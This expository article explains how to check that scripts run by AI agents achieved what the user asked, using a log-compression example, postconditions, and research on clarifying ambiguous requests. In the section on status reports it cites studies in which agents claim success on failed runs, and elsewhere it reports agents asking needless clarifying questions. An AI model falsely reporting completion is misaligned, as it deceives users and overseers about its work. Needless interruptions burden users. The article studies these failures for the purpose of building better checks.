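# Checking that code run by an AI agent did what was asked

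## What it means for a script to have done what was asked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer system. Many agents act by writing and running code, such as a shell command that moves files, a short Python program, or a database query. In this section, "script" means any such code, and "request" means what the user asked for in ordinary language. Operators commonly restrict agents with prohibitions, which are rules against specific effects, such as deleting files outside one directory or sending data over the network. Prohibitions limit the damage an agent can do, but they can't establish whether it did the job, because a script that does nothing violates none of them.

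### One request and three scripts

Suppose a user asks an agent to do a maintenance job on a server: "Compress the logs older than 30 days in /srv/app/logs and remove the originals." The directory holds eight log files, all with names ending in `.log`, last modified 2, 12, 29.5, 30.5, 31.5, 45, 90 and 400 days ago. A correct run replaces each of the five logs older than 30 days with a compressed file and leaves the other three unchanged. The agent might run any of the following three scripts.

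```
# Script A: does nothing
true

# Script B: deletes the five old logs
find /srv/app/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mmin +43200 -delete

# Script C: compresses the five old logs and removes the originals
find /srv/app/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mmin +43200 -exec gzip {} +
```

The `-mmin +43200` condition makes `find` select files last modified more than 43,200 minutes (30 days) ago. Script B deletes these files. Script C runs `gzip` on them, which writes a compressed copy of each file, with `.gz` added to the name, and then deletes the original. The table checks the three scripts against four prohibitions and, in the last row, against a statement of what the user wanted.

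| Rule | A (nothing) | B (deletes) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing outside /srv/app/logs | kept | kept | kept |
| Leave logs of 30 days or younger alone | kept | kept | kept |
| Delete no file | kept | broken | broken |
| Delete no log that lacks a complete compressed copy | kept | broken | kept |
| The five old logs exist in compressed form and the originals are gone | fails | fails | holds |

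An operator might write the top two rules in advance for any job in that directory, and they do not distinguish between the three scripts. The ban on deletion blocks script B but also the correct script, since the user asked for the originals to be deleted. The fourth rule does separate B from C, but only someone who already knew the request could have written it, and it still allows A. Adding more prohibitions would not catch A, because prohibitions restrict effects and A has none.

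### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have had names for this split since 1977, when Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties (nothing bad happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the pair exact. They model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states; a program that stops simply repeats its final state for ever. A property is a set of such sequences. Write $\Sigma^\omega$ for all infinite sequences of states, $\Sigma^*$ for all finite ones, $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of the run $\sigma$, and $\sigma \models P$ when the run has the property $P$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

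$$\forall \sigma \in \Sigma^\omega:\ \sigma \not\models P \Rightarrow \exists i \ge 0\ \ \forall \beta \in \Sigma^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \not\models P.$$

In words, whenever a run breaks $P$, there is a definite moment after which no continuation can mend it. $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha \in \Sigma^*\ \ \exists \beta \in \Sigma^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \models P,$$

which is to say that every unfinished run could still turn out well. Alpern and Schneider note that a safety property can therefore never require that something happens at some point.

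The distinction between prohibitions and requests doesn't quite match the one between safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety properties include partial correctness, where the bad thing is stopping in a state other than the one the program should have reached. Script A breaks this safety property because it stops with five uncompressed logs on the disk. A script that hangs forever never stops in a wrong state, so it satisfies partial correctness but not termination, which is a liveness property. Total correctness combines partial correctness and termination, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

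Once a script has stopped, an ordinary program can check whether it did what the user asked by inspecting the finished state. A time limit handles scripts that hang. The requirement "stops within ten minutes" fails at a definite moment, so it counts as a safety property. In practice, the important distinction is between rules about effects, which a script that does nothing always follows, and requirements for the end state, which such a script usually fails to meet.

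Recent work applies safety and liveness properties to agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes a safety envelope, a set of states that an agent must never enter, and notes that an agent can respect its safety constraints and still perform poorly. The choice of liveness property also matters. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives the example that every user prompt must eventually receive a final response. An agent that runs script A and answers "Done" satisfies this property, but the property covers only the conversation, and the user cared about the log directory.

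### The parts of a specification

A specification is a written statement of what must hold, and here it must be precise enough for a machine to check. It has up to three parts. The precondition is what must be true before the script starts for the rest to apply. In this case, the directory exists, the agent may write to it, and the disk has room for the compressed copies. The postcondition is what must be true once the script has finished. Here, each of the five old logs has a compressed copy that unpacks to exactly the original bytes, and the five originals are gone. The frame condition is that everything else stays as it was, including the three younger logs and the rest of the system. People tend to leave the frame condition unstated, but without it, a script that compressed all eight logs would meet the specification.

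The last two parts both compare the system after the run with the system before it. After script B runs, nothing on the disk shows what the five logs contained, so anyone who wants to compare their bytes has to record them before the run.

A script that does nothing can still satisfy a postcondition. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a postcondition that GPT-4 wrote for a function meant to return the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, and the result to have no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The fix was to change "only if" to "if and only if", so that every element common to both lists must also be in the result. The counterpart for the logs would be "every `.gz` file in the directory comes from a log older than 30 days". That is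 true of a directory with no `.gz` files, so, like a prohibition, it can be met by doing nothing.

A check is any procedure that judges whether a run achieved the request. It needs an oracle, which is whatever supplies the right answer to compare against. For the logs, the oracle could be a list of the five file names with a checksum of each file's contents. There is no oracle to look up for the specification itself, and Lahiri argues that only the user can serve as one.

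A check can be wrong in two ways. A false pass accepts a wrong result. If the check only confirms that no `.log` file older than 30 days remains, it accepts script B, and the user goes on believing that five deleted logs are safely in storage. A false alarm rejects a right result, as when the check looks for names ending in `.gz` but the script used `xz`, a different compression program, and the user had no preference. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, and the tests assume a particular path, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. Both error rates can be measured by running the check on results already known to be right or wrong. For the logs, a false alarm wastes some work, whereas a false pass may mean the data is lost.

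### Exit codes and status reports

When a program ends, it returns a number called its exit status, and by convention zero means success. All three scripts above exit with zero. The status indicates whether the program met an error that its author thought to report, not whether the user got what they wanted. It can also miss errors. If the agent had ended script C with `\;` instead of `+`, a common variant that starts `gzip` once per file, `find` would exit with zero even if every `gzip` had failed on a full disk.

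*RECEIPT* (2026), a study of the commands that agents run with nobody there to answer a prompt, uses the term "false return" for a call that returns status zero without performing the requested action. For example, `rm -i` asks before each deletion, and if it gets no input, it deletes nothing and exits with zero. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios* (2026) found that some command-line tools that agents had built from scratch also ran without a fault, exited with zero and changed nothing on the system. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined commercial data services that agents call as tools and found one whose job-type filter returned a success code and zero rows for "internship" because the service did not recognise the word. An agent cannot tell that reply from one that means there are no internships.

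An agent's own account of its work is weaker evidence than one might expect. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript, which is everything the agent said and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the system. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim completion when the system state shows otherwise, which it calls false success. The larger of its two data sets holds 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service, by agents from eight model families. Of these runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures the agent told the customer that the job was done. That is about one run in sixteen overall, so most claims of completion were true. But among airline and retail failures, the share with a false claim of success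 was 45 to 48%, and it ranged by model from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, agents that filed an explicit verdict on their own failed runs reported success in 1,425 of 1,879 cases. Those agents ran on older models, and the figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure.

An agent's claim of completion changes the odds that a run succeeded only a little, so a user can't rely on it to identify which runs to distrust. Having a second model read the transcript does not work much better. Advani tried five judge models under several prompts, including one that supplied the full task specification, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The judges relied on confident closing language, which is common in false successes.

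It is less clear why an agent would report success after doing nothing. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which studied agents acting in simulated physical surroundings, found such reports even when the agent had made no progress, but could not determine whether the model had misjudged the situation or was using the report as a default way to exit. More hopefully, false success fell to 3% of failures in Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated user could inspect the state independently. This result rests on 15 cases in a single domain, and Advani offers it only as a hypothesis. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) sensibly recommends using the agent's status report for diagnosis, but never as the sole authority when trusted records of the run can supply the same fact.

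### From what the user wants to what the script does

Inspecting the end state settles whether a script met its specification. Whether the specification was the right one is a further question, and the standard way of setting it out comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), a paper in which, as Zave sums it up, the environment is "the only thing" that matters when it comes to requirements. It has four terms. The requirement $R$ is what the customer wants to be true of the world. The domain assumptions $W$ describe the world as it is anyway, or in the wording of the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the paper, "without or in spite of the machine". The specification $S$ also states a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly; Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that it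 should give the programmer enough to work from without any further knowledge of the environment. The program $P$ is what someone then builds. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, apply the scheme to software written by agents and state the condition for success in two parts:

$$S \wedge W \models R \qquad\text{and}\qquad P \models S.$$

The program satisfies the specification, and if the specification holds and the assumptions are true, the user has what they wanted. Sion and April name four gaps where this reasoning can fail, and each has a counterpart in the log directory.

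The requirement gap lies between $R$ and $S$. Suppose the specification requires "a compressed copy" and the user's log viewer opens only `gzip` files. A script that uses `xz` meets the specification but produces five files that the viewer can't open.

The conformance gap lies between $S$ and $P$. The specification covers logs "older than 30 days", but the agent writes `find -mtime +30`, which counts age in whole days and drops the fraction. The 30.5-day-old log counts as 30 days old, which is not more than 30, so it stays uncompressed.

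The model gap is the difference between $W$ and the live system. Measuring a file's age by its modification time assumes that the time is accurate. If an administrator restored the directory from a backup last week and the restore reset the modification times, the 400-day-old log looks a week old. The script then skips the oldest file in the directory, even though it follows its specification exactly.

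The evaluation gap is the difference between $S$ and the tests the agent can see while it works. If the visible test checks only that there are five `.gz` files, five empty ones will pass. Sion and April address this by hiding some of the tests from the agent that writes the program.

Checking a script against its specification can close only the conformance gap, as Sion and April point out. A person has to approve the specification, and the assumptions have to be corrected using evidence from real runs. In their experiment, the agent's final programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, which suggests that conformance may be the lesser worry for a strong model. But the experiment covered three small services, each specified by ten carefully worded requirements. A one-sentence request about old logs gives an agent far more room to go wrong before it writes any code.

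A check that asks whether the script achieved something, as opposed to whether it avoided something, can take these forms:

- **Postcondition:** a statement about the system after the run, such as "each of the five old logs survives only as a compressed copy that unpacks to the original bytes".
- **Desired state:** a description of how the directory should end up, without the steps, which a tool compares with how it is.
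- **Acceptance test:** a trial on known input with a known right result, such as a run on a copy of the eight logs.
- **Comparison with a reference:** the agent's result set beside that of a script or query taken to be correct.

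## Settling what the request means before the script runs

All of these checks depend on someone's reading of the request. If that reading is wrong, the check accepts a script that does the wrong thing. In an example from Lahiri, a user asks a model to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with the repeated number removed entirely. Suppose the user wants [1, 3, 4] but the model chooses the other reading. It writes a function that keeps one copy of each number, then a postcondition requiring the result to contain every number from the input exactly once. The function meets the postcondition on every possible list, and a proof of that would be sound, but the user would still have the wrong function.

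A misunderstanding of the request is easiest to fix before the agent runs anything, especially if the script deletes files. Someone has to notice that the request can be read in more than one way, and then either find out which meaning the user intended or pick one and write the choice down.

### Kinds of gap

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests how well coding agents ask for clarification. It takes 750 clear programming tasks and makes each one unclear in three ways: removing the goal, removing a premise (a technical constraint the solution depends on), or replacing a precise term with a vague one.

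All three can happen to the log request. "The logs in /srv/app/logs go back more than a year" describes the situation but has no goal. The actual request has a goal but doesn't include the user's reason for it, which can settle other questions. Whether logs in subfolders count is a missing premise, but if the user wants to free space on a nearly full disk, they probably do. "Older" is a vague term because a log's age could come from its modification time or from a date in its name.

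Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyCoder*, define gaps by their effect on the set of possible solutions. Let $Q$ be the requirements that the request states, $H$ the set of all scripts that satisfy $Q$, and $H^*$ the set of scripts that the user would accept. The request is ambiguous if

$$\exists h \in H:\ h \notin H^*,$$

so at least one script does everything the request says and the user would still reject it. A difference that the user doesn't care about, such as how hard `gzip` tries to shrink a file, creates no ambiguity under this definition. A request is incomplete if adding some missing requirement to $Q$ would narrow $H$ down to exactly $H^*$. Wu and colleagues note that every incomplete request is also ambiguous. Taken strictly, the converse holds as well, since one can always add the requirement "is a script the user would accept". The distinction is still useful in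 practice, because it tells the agent whether to ask about a word in the request or about something the request leaves out.

Their last category, inconsistency, has no counterpart in *ClarEval*. A request is inconsistent if $H$ is empty, meaning no script can satisfy all of $Q$. Their example is a function whose description says to add 1 to each number, but whose sample output shows 2 added. The log request becomes inconsistent if the operator has also banned all file deletion. Guessing can't resolve that conflict, so either the user or the operator has to change an instruction.

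By writing script C, which compresses the old logs and removes the originals, the agent has already answered several open questions without mentioning them.

| Open question | Kind of gap | What script C does |
|---|---|---|
| Does "older" refer to the modification time or to a date in the file name? | vague term | uses the modification time |
| Does "logs" include files with names like `app.log.1`? | vague term | skips them |
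| Do logs in subfolders count? | missing premise | compresses them too, because `find` searches subfolders by default |
| What should happen to files that are already compressed? | missing premise | skips them, because their names end in `.gz` |
| What if `app.log` and `app.log.gz` both exist? | missing premise | leaves `app.log` as it is, unless someone is there to approve overwriting |

If the directory contains only the eight `.log` files, the last four answers make no difference, and a check run there would pass whatever the agent decided. They matter once the user schedules the script to run monthly, because the directory will then hold compressed files from earlier runs.

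### Noticing, asking and using the answer

Coding agents rarely raise such questions unprompted. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether an agent notices missing information, asks a useful question, and makes good use of the answer. It used 500 GitHub issues (reports of problems in open-source Python projects), each with tests that show whether a fix works. GPT-4o wrote a vaguer summary of each issue. In the Full setting, the agent saw the original issue. In the Hidden setting, it saw only the summary and could not ask questions. In the Interaction setting, it saw the summary and could question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, who had the original issue and answered only from it.

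When the instructions forced agents to ask questions, all six models resolved more issues than in the Hidden setting, with a relative gain of up to 74%. None matched its own results in the Full setting. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full performance, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

The agents were weaker at noticing when a request left out information. In this experiment, each agent received either a full issue or a summary, and could ask questions. Under a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the summaries and Claude Haiku 3.5 on 97%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when told that questions were critical to success. That stronger wording cut Sonnet 4's misses to 18%, and Sonnet 4 asked needless questions on only 3% of the full issues. Llama, given the same wording, asked needless questions on 93% of the full issues. An operator therefore can't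 assume that an instruction to ask questions will work as well with another model.

Sonnet 4 needed about four questions per issue to learn roughly as much as Qwen 3 Coder did from six, because it read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. The same approach would help with the logs. The agent can list the directory to check for subfolders, but it has to ask the user what "older" means.

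These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one. The summaries were also vaguer in some ways than real unclear issues, which more often include error messages and code.

Li and colleagues tested eleven agents, most of them released in 2025, in scripted conversations. The agents recovered between 38.5% (CodeLlama-70B) and 95.1% (GPT5-Coder) of the missing premises. GPT5-Coder tended to put its questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail at a time and identified the next one it needed only after getting an answer.

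They also measured how well GPT-4o does when it has to guess. It solved 89% of the tasks after clarification but 9% of the damaged versions, and just under 7% of those with vague terms, the hardest kind. The choice of tasks partly explains the gap, since human reviewers had kept only those that nobody could solve without making assumptions. The result shows how badly guessing goes on such tasks, but not how common they are among real requests.

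An agent that learns more about what the user wants does not always write a better program. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a short, vague product request and asked them to build the whole program. The benchmark has 480 tasks in 12 programming languages. An agent could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and the user answered only from a fixed list of hidden requirements. Of the six models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases, at 38.2%. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements than Opus (73.7% against 69.6%) but passed slightly fewer test cases, at 37.2%.

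Further experiments, with GLM-5.1 on 50 of the smaller tasks, support the same conclusion. Raising the limit from 8 questions to 16 lifted the pass rate from 22.9% to 37.4%. With a limit of 24, the agent uncovered still more requirements, but the pass rate fell to 34.4%. Giving the agent example cases as files it could run helped most, raising the pass rate from 37.4% to 61.8%. The agent could have obtained the same examples by asking, so the improvement seems to come from having them in a form it could test against.

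Another new benchmark, *SWE-Clar* (2026), has the agent question a simulated client and then build the software without further guidance. It scores what the agent learned and what it built separately.

### Finding ambiguity by disagreement

An agent that doesn't notice a gap in a request can sometimes find it by writing several candidate scripts and looking for an input on which they behave differently. It then shows that input to the user. A user who would never think to specify how to treat a recently restored log can easily say what should happen to one when asked.

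TiCoder, a tool that *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, does this for single Python functions. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure in detail. A model writes a number of candidate functions and a number of tests, each of which claims that a certain input gives a certain output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly. If $G_t^+$ is the set of candidates that pass test $t$ and $G_t^-$ the set that fail it, the score of the test is

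$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)},$$

or zero if both sets are empty. An even split scores 1 and lets TiCoder discard half the candidates whichever way the user answers. A test on which all the candidates agree scores 0.

The user then says whether the test is right. If the user says yes, TiCoder drops the candidates that fail the test, and if the user says no, it drops those that pass. The user can also answer "undefined" if the function isn't meant to handle that input, such as a negative number for a square root, and TiCoder then keeps all the candidates. This repeats until no useful tests remain or the user has answered a set number of questions. TiCoder keeps the tests that the user approved with the code.

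Suppose a model writes five candidate scripts for the log request. Three of them use the modification time, and two use a date in the file name. All of them search subfolders except one of the three that use the modification time. The model also proposes these tests:

- A log dated 90 days ago in its name, but modified yesterday, gets compressed. Two candidates pass and three fail, so the score is 2/3.
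- A 45-day-old log in a subfolder gets compressed. Four pass and one fails, for a score of 1/4.
- A 45-day-old log in the main directory gets compressed. All five pass, so the score is 0.

The user sees the test about the recently modified log first. If the answer is no, the two candidates that go by file name drop out. The subfolder test splits the remaining three two to one, so it comes next. After the second answer, the user has settled both questions. Unlike TiCoder's functions, these scripts change files on disk, so each candidate needs its own disposable copy of the directory to run in.

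Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people, each of whom did three small Python tasks. In each task, the participant had to find the one correct function among five suggestions. Participants judged correctly 40% of the time with an ordinary assistant, which showed all five. They were correct 84% of the time with a version of TiCoder that first asked them to mark two tests as pass or fail, then removed the suggestions their answers ruled out. With another version, which asked them to type the expected output, they were correct 64% of the time. Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants reported a lower mental load with both versions of TiCoder, and the differences in time were not significant.

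The study was small, with fifteen participants and three short tasks. Nine of the participants worked in academia, though Lahiri describes the group as professional developers. They also started from a clear task description, so the study measured how well people can spot wrong code when they already know what they want. It did not test whether the questions would help someone discover a gap in their own request.

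Users' answers can be wrong too. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to type the answer themselves wrote 3. A wrong answer like this makes TiCoder discard every correct candidate program, so Fakhoury and colleagues think users must be able to skip a question.

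Disagreement among candidate programs is an imperfect sign that a request is ambiguous. If every candidate misreads the request in the same way, there is no disagreement to show the user. If the candidates differ because one has a bug, the user gets a question that the request already answers. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the second problem using ClarifyGPT, an earlier tool that asks the user a question when sampled programs disagree. Averaged over four recent models, only 17% of ClarifyGPT's questions matched one of the benchmark's key questions.

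CONTRA starts from the question instead. It first discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it proposes two plausible answers and has the model write three programs for each answer. All six programs run on the same seven or more inputs. An output counts for an answer only if at least two of its three programs agree on it, so a single buggy program can't make the answers appear to differ. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

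With this method, 45% of the questions asked matched a key question, and they covered 38% of the key questions, compared with 28% for ClarifyGPT. Some of the same researchers worked on both the method and the benchmark, which is a reason to wait for a test elsewhere. The final programs barely improved, with 64.6% of GPT-5.5's programs passing the benchmark's tests, compared with 62.5% when the model decided for itself whether to ask.

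### When to ask and when to assume

Asking the user a question is worthwhile when $pc > q$, where $p$ is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, $c$ is the time lost to a wrong guess and $q$ is the time the interruption takes from the user. Suppose the user needs one minute to answer. If choosing the wrong compression format would mean spending five minutes converting the files, the agent should ask only when the chance of a wrong guess is above 20%. If a misreading would delete logs that hold a day's work, or 480 minutes, it should ask when the chance is above about 0.2%.

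The *Ambig-SWE* results suggest that agents are poor judges of $p$. Left to decide for itself, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the key questions in Fang and colleagues' benchmark, although 59% of the questions it did ask were key ones. Unnecessary questions are also common. With the same underlying model, the coding tool OpenHands asked at least one question on 32.5% of tasks that needed none, while Claude Code did so on 5%.

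A rule for when an agent should ask questions can be hard to find. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an engineering agent that turned written briefs into specifications for topology optimisation, a way of computing where a structural part needs material. The agent asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Limiting it to questions about items it had tagged as assumed stopped this, but the agent then failed to ask about some of those items and so lost three correct results.

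The harm from a wrong guess is often easier to judge than the chance of one, because it depends largely on whether the agent can undo the command. Compression is reversible, so if a user asks for older files to be compressed, misreading "older" does little harm as long as the script only compresses files and the user finds out. Deleting files with no backup is irreversible, so an agent should ask first even when it is fairly sure what the user meant.

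If the job runs at night and nobody can answer questions, the agent can choose the interpretation of the request that changes the least. For the logs, that means compressing only files that are old by both their modification time and the date in their names. This may leave uncompressed some files that the user wanted compressed, but a second run can fix that.

### Recording an assumption

An agent that makes an assumption should record it in a form that a person can review and a machine can test. A general remark that it made assumptions has little value. In the topology-optimisation study, the agent's notes mentioned an assumption for five of six wrong specifications, but also for 19 of 41 right ones.

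Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code that reports each decision in three parts: what the request left open, what the agent chose, and a plausible alternative. They compared Claude Code with and without it on 40 small changes to Python projects. Only 2.9% of the decisions in Claude Code's own final reports included all three parts, and the plugin raised this to 46.3%. A second model in the plugin also reviews the code without seeing the agent's report. Of the 262 decisions that the plugin collected, 116 came only from this review, so an agent's own list of its assumptions is likely to be incomplete.

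Where possible, the plugin adds a test that passes on the agent's version and fails on the alternative. A record for the log request could look like this:

```
open:         does "older" mean modification time or date in the file name?
chosen:       modification time
alternative:  date in the file name
confirmed:    no
test:         a log dated 90 days ago in its name but modified yesterday
              is still uncompressed after the run
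```

The test makes the record useful later. If someone rewrites the script next year to go by file name, the test fails, and the record shows which decision changed. If the user reads the record and prefers the alternative, the agent knows which line of the script to correct and which test to reverse. Until the user confirms the interpretation, the `confirmed` field should appear next to the result of any check, since a pass shows that the script did what the user wanted only if "older" refers to the modification time.

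## Writing the request as postconditions

Suppose the user has confirmed that "older" refers to modification time, that logs in subfolders are included, and that the copies should be `gzip` files. Someone, usually the agent, must then turn the request into statements that a program can test against the system's final state.

### From a sentence to a statement

In the request, the phrase "the logs older than 30 days" picks out a set of files, and the verbs "compress" and "remove" describe what should happen to each file in it.

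The check has to fix the set before the run, because a successful script removes the files that belong to it. It also needs a recorded start time, since a log just under 30 days old could cross the limit while a slow script is working. Write $t_0$ for the start time and $m(p)$ for the modification time, at that moment, of the file at path $p$. The set of old logs is

$$O = \{\,p : p \text{ is a .log file under /srv/app/logs and } t_0 - m(p) > 30 \text{ days}\,\}.$$

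In the example, $O$ has five members.

A postcondition restates a verb in the request as a fact about the end state. "Remove the originals" means that no file exists at the old path. "Compress" is harder to restate because it describes an action, and a check can only be run on the resulting file. The user needs to be able to recover the log from that file, so the postcondition should require that unpacking it gives exactly the original bytes.

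Write $F_0(p)$ and $F_1(p)$ for the contents of the file at $p$ before and after the run, or $\bot$ if there is no file. Write $p'$ for the path $p$ with `.gz` added, and $O'$ for the set of these new paths. The postcondition is

$$\forall p \in O:\quad F_1(p) = \bot \ \wedge\ F_1(p') \neq \bot \ \wedge\ \mathrm{unpack}(F_1(p')) = F_0(p),$$

and the frame condition is

$$\forall q \notin O \cup O':\quad F_1(q) = F_0(q).$$

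There is also a precondition that $F_0(p') = \bot$ for every $p$ in $O$. Without it, if an earlier job had left an `app.log.gz`, the postcondition and the frame condition would conflict with whatever else the user wants done with that file.

This Python program tests the three conditions inside the log directory:

```python
import gzip, subprocess, time
from hashlib import sha256
from pathlib import Path

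ROOT = Path("/srv/app/logs")

def contents():
    return {p: sha256(p.read_bytes()).hexdigest()
            for p in ROOT.rglob("*") if p.is_file()}

def gz(p):
    return Path(f"{p}.gz")

# before the run
start = time.time()
before = contents()
old = {p for p in before
       if p.suffix == ".log" and start - p.stat().st_mtime > 30 * 86400}
assert old                                             # there is work to do
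assert not any(gz(p) in before for p in old)           # precondition

subprocess.run(["sh", "/tmp/script.sh"], timeout=600)  # the agent's script

# after the run
after = contents()
for p in old:
    assert p not in after                              # original gone
    assert gz(p) in after                              # copy exists
    data = gzip.decompress(gz(p).read_bytes())
    assert sha256(data).hexdigest() == before[p]       # same bytes
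new = {gz(p) for p in old}
assert ({p: h for p, h in after.items() if p not in new} ==
        {p: h for p, h in before.items() if p not in old})  # rest unchanged
```

The program stores a SHA-256 checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's bytes, in place of the contents.

The line `assert old` stops the program if `old` is empty. Without it, a mistyped directory name would leave `old` empty, and the program would accept any script, whatever it did to the real directory, because a statement about every member of an empty set is true. In a monthly job, an empty set may just mean that no log has passed the limit, so the program should then report that and stop.

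The last assertion can raise a false alarm if the application appends a line to a recent log during the run. A looser version would require only that the new contents begin with the old ones. The assertion also checks less than the formula requires, since it ignores files outside the directory and changes to owners or permissions.

### What a weak version lets through

The weak check from earlier, that no log older than 30 days remains, is tempting because one line of shell can test it.

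```
test -z "$(find /srv/app/logs -name '*.log' -mmin +43200)"
```

This needs no snapshot, but it refers only to $F_1$, the state after the run, so it can't distinguish a compressed log from a deleted one. It accepts script B, a script that renames each `app.log` to `app.log.old`, and a script that runs `touch` on every file, which resets the modification times to the present.

The full postcondition closes these holes clause by clause. In the table, each column adds a clause to the check in the column before.

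| Script | No old `.log` remains | + each has a `.gz` file | + it unpacks to the original | + all else unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing (A) | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Deletes the old logs (B) | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Deletes them, writes five empty `.gz` files | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Compresses all eight logs | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
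| Compresses the five old logs (C) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The second column requires `gzip` because the user chose it. If the user had no preference, the clause should accept any format that the programs on a named list can unpack.

### From single examples to proofs

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri places specifications on a spectrum from partial to complete, with tests at the partial end. A test gives one input and the expected output, for instance that a 45-day-old log in a sample directory ends up as a `.gz` file with the same contents. Tests take little effort, and the agent can run them on a disposable copy before it touches the server. They can't reveal problems that don't occur in the sample, such as a log the agent has no permission to read.

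Run-time assertions, like those above, come next. Lahiri considers it a limitation that they detect an error only when one occurs. This matters less for a script that runs once, because the user cares only about that run. The greater problem is that the logs are already gone by the time the assertions reject script B. A safer script would run `gzip -k`, which keeps the originals, and delete them only after the byte comparison passed.

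Logical contracts are stronger. The author writes them in a language such as Dafny, F\* or Verus, and a program verifier tries to prove, before anything runs, that the code meets them for every possible input. The verifier would therefore reject script B in time, and a proof would cover next year's directory as well as today's. The difficulty is describing the environment the code runs in. Script C is one line of shell, but a proof about it needs a formal account of `find`, `gzip` and the file system. Such accounts take a lot of work. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, recalls that the developers of SLAM, a tool for verifying device drivers, spent decades building and maintaining models of the operating system. A proof also won't cover what happens when the disk fills up if the model of the file system leaves out that possibility.

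Some small special-purpose languages go furthest, with specifications complete enough for a tool to generate the correct program from them. One such system, 3DGen, has turned the prose standards for 20 network protocol formats into verified parsers. That effort makes sense for code that millions of machines will run, but for one night's log maintenance, a trial on a copy followed by the run-time check gives most of the benefit.

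Most research along this spectrum concerns self-contained functions that take an input and return an output. Lahiri lists side effects and changing state among the open problems, and everything the log script does is a side effect. The results below on how well models write and judge specifications therefore come from simpler conditions than those on a server.

### Postconditions written by language models

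Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) published an early measurement in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model StarChat the descriptions of 164 small Python functions from EvalPlus, a benchmark with about 775 tests per problem. A base prompt asked for a postcondition without limiting its scope, and a simple prompt asked for one that captured a single aspect of the function. They tried each prompt with and without a correct solution. Including the solution made no significant difference to how many postconditions were correct.

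A postcondition counted as correct if a known good solution satisfied it on every test. GPT-4 did best when it was given the simple prompt and no solution. In that setup, 77% of its postconditions were correct, and at least one of the ten it wrote for each problem was correct for 158 of the 164 problems.

A correct postcondition may check nothing, since `assert True` is correct for every function. Endres and colleagues therefore collected wrong programs for each problem and measured how many of them each correct postcondition rejected. With the simple prompt, GPT-4's correct postconditions rejected 52% of the wrong programs on average. With the base prompt, the correct ones rejected 85%, but only 63% of the postconditions were correct.

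Postconditions that required part of the result to equal a computed value rejected 89% of wrong programs, while those that included a check on the result's type rejected only 27%. Nearly half of the postconditions that the researchers classified by hand included a type check. For the logs, "the directory contains `.gz` files" resembles a type check, while the byte comparison is an equality check. In *Beyond Code Generation*, He, Zhai and Pan (2024) sorted postconditions into ten types to grade the open models of that time. They put type checks at the lowest level and equality checks near the top, so they expected weaker models to struggle with the more useful statements.

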